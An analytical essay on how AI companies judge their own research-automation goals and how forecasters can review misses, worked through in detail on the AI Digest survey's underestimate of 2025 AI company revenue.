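In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. The deadline was clear, but "intern" has no agreed meaning, and OpenAI was judging its own success.

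Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 could support either verdict. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A human intern who failed at most two-to-four-hour tasks might seem disappointing, but an AI agent can attempt many at once. Staff chose which tasks to give the agents, so some of the rise since March may be due to staff learning what the agents are good at.

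OpenAI would have narrowly missed its goal if it had defined success in advance as completing half of such tasks, but would have met it if it had chosen a third. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it still has time to say how it will judge success. A simple rule would be to require a set success rate on a random sample of real research tasks, graded by people who do not know whether a human or an AI did the work.

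Google DeepMind has given differing explanations for why its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on an internal index of ability, though nobody disputes the score itself. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, the company reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the model's score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains.

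These statements may be compatible, since they came weeks apart and "organisational investment" could include tools that use AI. To find out, the company could use the relationship between computing power and scores in its earlier models to estimate what score the extra computing power alone would have produced, then compare that estimate with the actual score. The difference would still include the effects of both better AI tools and better human ideas.

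Safeguards can depend on how a company explains faster progress. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial reason. A doubling due only to more chips would not count. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, comes close to meeting these conditions. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. A company that had decided beforehand how to attribute progress would find it harder to choose the explanation that requires the fewest safeguards.

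### Laws that could prompt reviews

All these reviews were voluntary, and companies can stop publishing them. New US state laws make some reporting compulsory. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these laws grew partly out of the companies' own commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

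An incident report can give a reviewer a dated account written before people settle on a convenient story. But 72 hours is rarely enough time to explain why an incident happened, even if it is enough to describe it. The UK AI Security Institute's replays, for example, appeared about three months after the incident. A fuller review has to follow the report, and companies can choose whether to do one. OpenAI's governance framework says that staff will determine the root cause of a safety incident, but that the company may hold a retrospective to record the lessons "if needed".

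Incidents are also a poor way to choose which forecasts to examine. OpenAI's framework defines the risks these laws cover as including events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Such rules probably wouldn't cover an over-flattering chatbot, or a model that reached a dangerous ability two years earlier than its maker expected but harmed nobody. A company should study the second kind of miss because the next one may cause harm.

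Audits on a fixed timetable avoid this problem. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits will take place whether or not anything went wrong that year. But auditors who check only whether a company has followed its own framework will examine its forecasts only if the framework requires them. Anthropic could restore its old rule that staff predict the next round of test results, and add a requirement to publish the errors. An auditor could then confirm that the forecasts were made before the tests, even if the company had good reasons to keep some details secret.

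## A review procedure for AI forecasts, worked through on one miss

Until someone runs that experiment, forecasters have to choose a way of reviewing their misses without knowing how much it will help. A review of a single forecast can take eight steps:

1. Find what the forecasters wrote down before the outcome, and the rule for judging it.
2. Score the forecast, and check the error against the stated uncertainty.
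3. Compare the forecast with a simple extrapolation from the same information.
4. Split the error into parts.
5. Look for the same fault in other forecasts, including successful ones.
6. Choose one change to the method.
7. Test the change on old data.
8. Set a date for checking whether it helped.

The AI Digest survey's forecast of AI companies' revenue is a good case for trying this procedure because the organisers published both the results and the information they gave respondents.

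### The survey and its results

AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It found most of its 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The respondents expected AI to advance quickly, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

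| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outturn |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | 65% | Yes |
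| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical and nuclear rating to high | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | 40% | Cancelled |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most benchmark forecasts were close, but the one for Cybench was not. Respondents underestimated biological and chemical risk, mainly because they doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. The largest surprise was revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast.

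### Opening the record

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, reproduce the revenue question as respondents saw it. It asked for annualised revenue, meaning one month's revenue times 12, and listed these figures:

| Company | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.3 billion in October 2023, $1.6 billion in December 2023, $3.4 billion in June 2024, $3.6 billion in August 2024 |
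| Anthropic | $0.1 billion in September 2023, about $1 billion projected for the end of 2024 |
| xAI | $0.1 billion in November 2024 |

The latest figures add up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's figure was four months old by the end of 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at about $5.5 billion by then and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, for a total of about $6.4 billion.

A reviewer should also note some weaknesses in the record before blaming the forecasters. In 2025 xAI acquired the social network X, so the organisers had to estimate how much of its revenue came from AI. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud providers, while Anthropic counts the full price. But Anthropic's revenue was only about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so no reasonable adjustment to it would remove most of a $14.4 billion error.

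### Scoring the forecast

Revenue grows by multiplication, so it makes sense to score the forecast in logarithms as well as dollars. The error of $14.4 billion becomes

log error = ln(30.4 / 16) = 0.64.

Of the people who answered the revenue question, 111 also gave a valid 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual figure. The figure fell inside 64 of these intervals (57.7%) and outside the other 47. If everyone had been calibrated, we would expect about 22 misses. The 47 misses are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than 47 misses on separate questions would be, because a single surprise caused them all.

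Across the survey's seven numerical questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the actual result, close to the intended 80%. The respondents were therefore not generally overconfident, and the problem was more specific to revenue. Advising them to widen every interval would have made some good forecasts worse.

### Comparing it with a trend

A respondent could have made a benchmark forecast from the figures in the question. OpenAI's revenue grew 2.25-fold in the eight months from December 2023 to August 2024. At that pace it would grow 1.5-fold in the next four months and 3.4-fold in the following year. Anthropic's projected growth was tenfold in 15 months, or 6.3-fold in a year. The question gave only one figure for xAI, so the simplest forecast is no change.

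| Billions of dollars | Latest figure given | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 | 18.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| xAI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.7 | 6.5 | 24.6 |

This forecast is $5.8 billion too low. Its log error is 0.21, a third of the median respondent's. It also gets OpenAI's revenue for December 2024 almost exactly right, so respondents could have corrected the outdated figure without any new information.

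However, a reviewer who already knows the answer can easily choose a flattering trend. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $6.5 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. Extending that 3.1-fold growth for another year gives only about $20 billion. Both extrapolations beat the median respondent, but the margin depends on which trend the reviewer chooses.

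The question also included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 as a whole. If OpenAI's annualised revenue began the year at $5.5 billion, averaged $11.6 billion and rose by the same amount each month, it would end the year at 2 × 11.6 − 5.5, or $17.7 billion. With steady percentage growth, it would end at about $21 billion. Either figure for OpenAI alone is above the median forecast for all three companies. Respondents had some reason to discount a company's own projection, but few of them can have worked out what it implied.

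Other forecasters' predictions were also too low. In February 2025, nine people answered *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025), a question on Metaculus. Their median forecast was $18.2 billion, and they gave a 25% chance to anything above $26.2 billion and about 5% to anything above $40 billion. Nine forecasters are a small group, but their error suggests that the survey's respondents were not unusual in forecasting too low.

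### Splitting the error

The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the starting figure of $4.7 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.75-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. The log error therefore divides into

ln(6.4 / 4.7) + ln(4.75 / 3.40) = 0.31 + 0.33 = 0.64.

The outdated starting figure accounts for 48% of the miss and faster growth for 52%. In dollars, the starting figure accounts for either $5.8 billion or $8.1 billion of it, depending on which factor the reviewer corrects first.

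Epoch AI gives the starting figure a smaller role in the miss. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, only $3.2 billion above the median forecast and still far below actual revenue. Epoch AI concludes that extraordinary growth was the main cause of the miss.

But threefold growth from $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, not $16 billion. Epoch AI's calculation raises the starting figure but also uses a lower growth rate than the median forecast implied, and the lower rate hides part of the effect of the higher start. If a respondent expected threefold growth, the correct start would have added $5.1 billion to their forecast.

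The arithmetic can't settle the split, because it depends on how people reached their forecasts:

| How the respondent reasoned | Forecast from the figure supplied | Forecast from the correct figure | Share of log error due to the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied it by 3.4 | $16.0 billion | $21.8 billion | 48% |
| Multiplied it by 3 | $14.1 billion | $19.2 billion | 40% |
| Repeated the growth since the start of 2024 | $10.5 billion | $19.5 billion | 58% |
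| Guessed the total directly | $16.0 billion | $16.0 billion | 0% |

In the third row the outdated figure does its damage twice, since it lowers the starting point and also makes past growth look slower.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey and predicted about $17 billion, gives the one good account of how a respondent reasoned. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue, and at first thought this explained her error. She then realised that she must have multiplied the supplied figure by whatever growth seemed right, in which case the misreading made no difference. Her account and the written explanations that mention growth rates both support the first two rows of the table, so 40–50% is a reasonable estimate.

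Even the correct starting figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) puts OpenAI at $5 billion at the beginning of 2025, not $5.5 billion. With $5 billion, the starting figure would account for about 35% of the median's error instead of 48%.

### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

If outdated starting figures caused part of the revenue miss, they should have affected other questions too. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but the US AI Safety Institute published a higher one while the survey was still open. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) reports that o1 solved 45% of the 40 challenges. The survey's organisers did not know about this result.

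The median respondent expected a gain of 27 percentage points, from 35% to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, so the outdated 35% figure may explain 10 points of the 20-point error. This estimate assumes that respondents thought in terms of gains, and it doesn't account for points usually being harder to gain near the top of a test than in the middle.

The FrontierMath forecasts come closer to an experiment, because the best score changed while the survey was open. It was 2% at the start, and then OpenAI announced 24% for its o3 model. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the question, measured only 18.7% for o3. In both groups, then, the median forecast erred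 in the same direction as the starting figure. But different people answered before and after, and the announcement may also have changed respondents' views of AI progress in general.

SWE-Bench Verified doesn't fit the pattern. The median forecast was 7 points too high, even though respondents saw a starting score of 55% for several weeks and the best score rose to 62% in December 2024. The forecast of public concern was wrong despite an accurate starting figure. Inaccurate starting figures are a common fault, but they don't explain every miss, and the biological risk question needs a separate review.

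Other surveys have the same problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. The survey asked for the longest 80%-success time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year and gave 1.5 hours as the current figure. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's more capable Mythos model to its results.

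### One change, tested on old data

Based on the review, forecasters could expect faster growth or take more care over where growth starts. The second change is the better one to try first because it corrects a fault that appears in several questions and that forecasters could have noticed at the time.

The change is to record the date of each starting figure, look for a newer one, and carry the old figure forward at its recent growth rate if there is none. Published revenue figures allow a rough test. Each row of this table starts with a figure that was three to six months old and carries it forward at revenue's growth rate since the start of that year, or since December 2023 in the first row. The "half" column uses half that rate on a logarithmic scale, so 1.5-fold growth becomes √1.5, or 1.22-fold.

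| Billions of dollars | Left unchanged | Carried forward in full | Carried forward by half | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August to December 2024 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | 13 | 20 | 16 | about 21 |
| Anthropic, mid-2025 to December 2025 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Both, March to July 2026 | 55 | 123 | 82 | 105 |
| Anthropic, July to October 2026 | 65 | 152 | 99 | 81 |

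Most of the figures come from You and Bye. Anthropic's mid-2025 figure is from The Information (2025), and its latest is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The dates are approximate.

The change was suggested by the case in the first row, so that case can't count as a test. In the other four, the average log error is 0.54 if the forecaster leaves the old figure unchanged, 0.35 if they carry it forward in full, and 0.21 if they carry it forward by half. Carrying it forward in full worked very well for OpenAI in 2025 but badly for Anthropic in late 2026, when growth slowed and the unchanged figure would have been closer.

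Keeping half of the trend looks best in hindsight, but four overlapping cases from one boom are weak evidence. The AI Futures Project makes a milder adjustment of the same kind. Lifland and colleagues note that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold growth instead. On a logarithmic scale, that keeps 70–85% of the trend.

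The change would have improved the 2025 forecast only modestly. Carrying OpenAI's August figure forward by half raises the starting total from $4.7 billion to $5.5 billion, and 3.4-fold growth then gives $18.8 billion. This reduces the error from $14.4 billion to $11.6 billion, but a newer figure for OpenAI would have reduced it more.

### Setting a date to check

December 2026 offers a test on data that nobody could have used to design the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion at the end of July, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The three versions of the rule give different predictions for December:

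| Treatment of the July figure | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Left unchanged | $105 billion |
| Carried forward by half | about $164 billion |
| Carried forward in full | about $257 billion |

A team could set 31 January 2027 as the date to compare the forecasts with the actual result. One result will not be enough to show which rule is best, so the team should make the same comparison for forecasts of benchmark scores and computing power. It should also decide in advance how many results it needs before it keeps or drops the change.

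The survey will also give a second result, because AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated it in January 2026 with revenue among the questions. Cotra published her own revenue forecast for December 2026, with a median of $110 billion, a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She called the median roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase. Fivefold growth would give about $153 billion. A colleague who checked the arithmetic in January would have found the discrepancy while she could still correct it.

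By October, Anthropic's revenue alone had reached $81 billion, and OpenAI's had passed $40 billion in August. Unless OpenAI's revenue has since fallen, the total is already above Cotra's median. Her median would then be too low again, but the forecast would not be a miss, because the total is well within her range.

### How far to correct after a few errors

A known mistake, such as an outdated figure, needs a full correction. An average error is different because part of it is luck, so a forecaster should correct for only part of it. Suppose *n* past errors have an average of *ē* and a standard deviation of *s*. Suppose also that lasting biases in forecasts of this kind are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τ. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best estimate of the bias is

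correction = *ē* × *n* / (*n* + *s*² / τ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards zero. The pull is strong when there are few errors or they vary a lot.

Suppose a forecaster's average log error is 0.30, so outcomes are typically 35% above the forecasts. If *s* is 0.5 and τ is 0.25, then *s*²/τ² is 4. The weight on the average is 3/7 with three errors and 12/16 with twelve.

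| | Three errors | Twelve errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the average error | 43% | 75% |
| Correction to the log forecast | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Increase in the next forecast | 14% | 25% |
| Expected squared bias with no correction | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Expected squared bias after a full correction | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Expected squared bias after a shrunk correction | 0.036 | 0.016 |

The last three rows are averages over all the biases and samples of errors that these assumptions allow. With three errors, a full correction is worse on average than no correction, because it mostly adds noise. With twelve errors, a full correction helps a lot, and shrinkage does slightly better.

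Errors about AI are seldom independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then *n* errors are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, twelve errors are worth only 2.8. A team with twelve results from a single survey should therefore correct as cautiously as if it had three.

The growth error of 0.33 in the revenue forecast is one observation. Under the same assumptions, its weight is 1/5, which would raise the next forecast by about 7%. The year's actual growth would enter the next extrapolation separately, as new data.

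The formula assumes a constant bias. If the errors keep growing in the same direction, a forecaster should suspect a broken trend, as Castle and colleagues advise, and reconsider the growth rate instead of averaging the errors.

### When to review

A team should review its forecasts on fixed dates as well as after large misses. Fixed dates stop forecasters from waiting until the results look good. The State of AI Report, for example, grades all its predictions every year. An annual review is enough for slow-moving questions, but quarterly reviews are more useful for benchmark scores and revenue.

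The team needs to decide in advance which misses will trigger a review. Abiry and colleagues compare each new error with the typical size of past ones. Most AI forecasters have too few past errors for that, but they can review outcomes that fall outside their own stated intervals. A perfectly calibrated team that makes ten forecasts a quarter will, on average, see two outcomes fall outside its 80% intervals, or one if it uses 90% intervals. A team with time for one detailed review a quarter should therefore use 90% intervals.

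The trigger should also apply before the deadline. Around the middle of 2025, The Information reported that annualised revenue had passed $10 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. Their combined $14 billion was already about 60% above the $8.7 billion or so that a path from $4.7 billion to $16 billion would have reached by then. Anyone who checked would have known six months early that the forecast was probably too low. Forecasters who could still revise their answers did so, and the last estimate on another Metaculus version of the question (2024) was $29.8 billion. Cotra likewise reopened her time-horizon forecast after two months (Planned Obsolescence).

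Each review should include some successful forecasts, chosen at random. Suppose a team made 30 forecasts and missed six. Five of the six misses relied on an outdated figure, but so did 20 of the 24 successes. The share is 83% in both groups, so the outdated figures do not distinguish the misses from the successes. A team that reviewed only the misses could not see this and might blame the outdated figures.

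Successful forecasts can also hide faults. The median forecast for FrontierMath was within one point of the actual result only because the forecasts made before o3 and those made after it were wrong in opposite directions. A team that studied only its failures would have skipped that question and missed its best evidence about starting figures.

### What a small team can leave out

Experiments on hindsight support writing forecasts down, and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament support comparing them with a trend. Scoring also has some experimental support, but finding causes does not yet have any.

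Several other steps rest on judgement. To split an error, a reviewer has to guess how the forecasters reasoned, and the reviewer also has to choose τ, the trigger and the trend. It helps to try two or three reasonable options for each. If the conclusion changes, as the starting figure's share of the revenue miss does, the review should give the range of results.

A team of two or three people can skip formal tests of bias and efficiency until it has a dozen or so fairly independent errors. It does not need several rival models or an outside reviewer for every miss, though a colleague who did not make the forecast should check the grading. The team can replace the shrinkage formula with a rule of thumb, such as correcting for less than half of the average error until it has four independent errors. It also does not need to break small errors into parts.

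A review depends on the original record, which takes a few minutes per forecast to write and is impossible to recreate later. The record needs a number, an interval, the date and source of the starting figure, the rule for judging the result, and a sentence of reasoning. For the revenue question, the reasoning could have been as short as "$4.7 billion times 3.4; OpenAI figure is from August".
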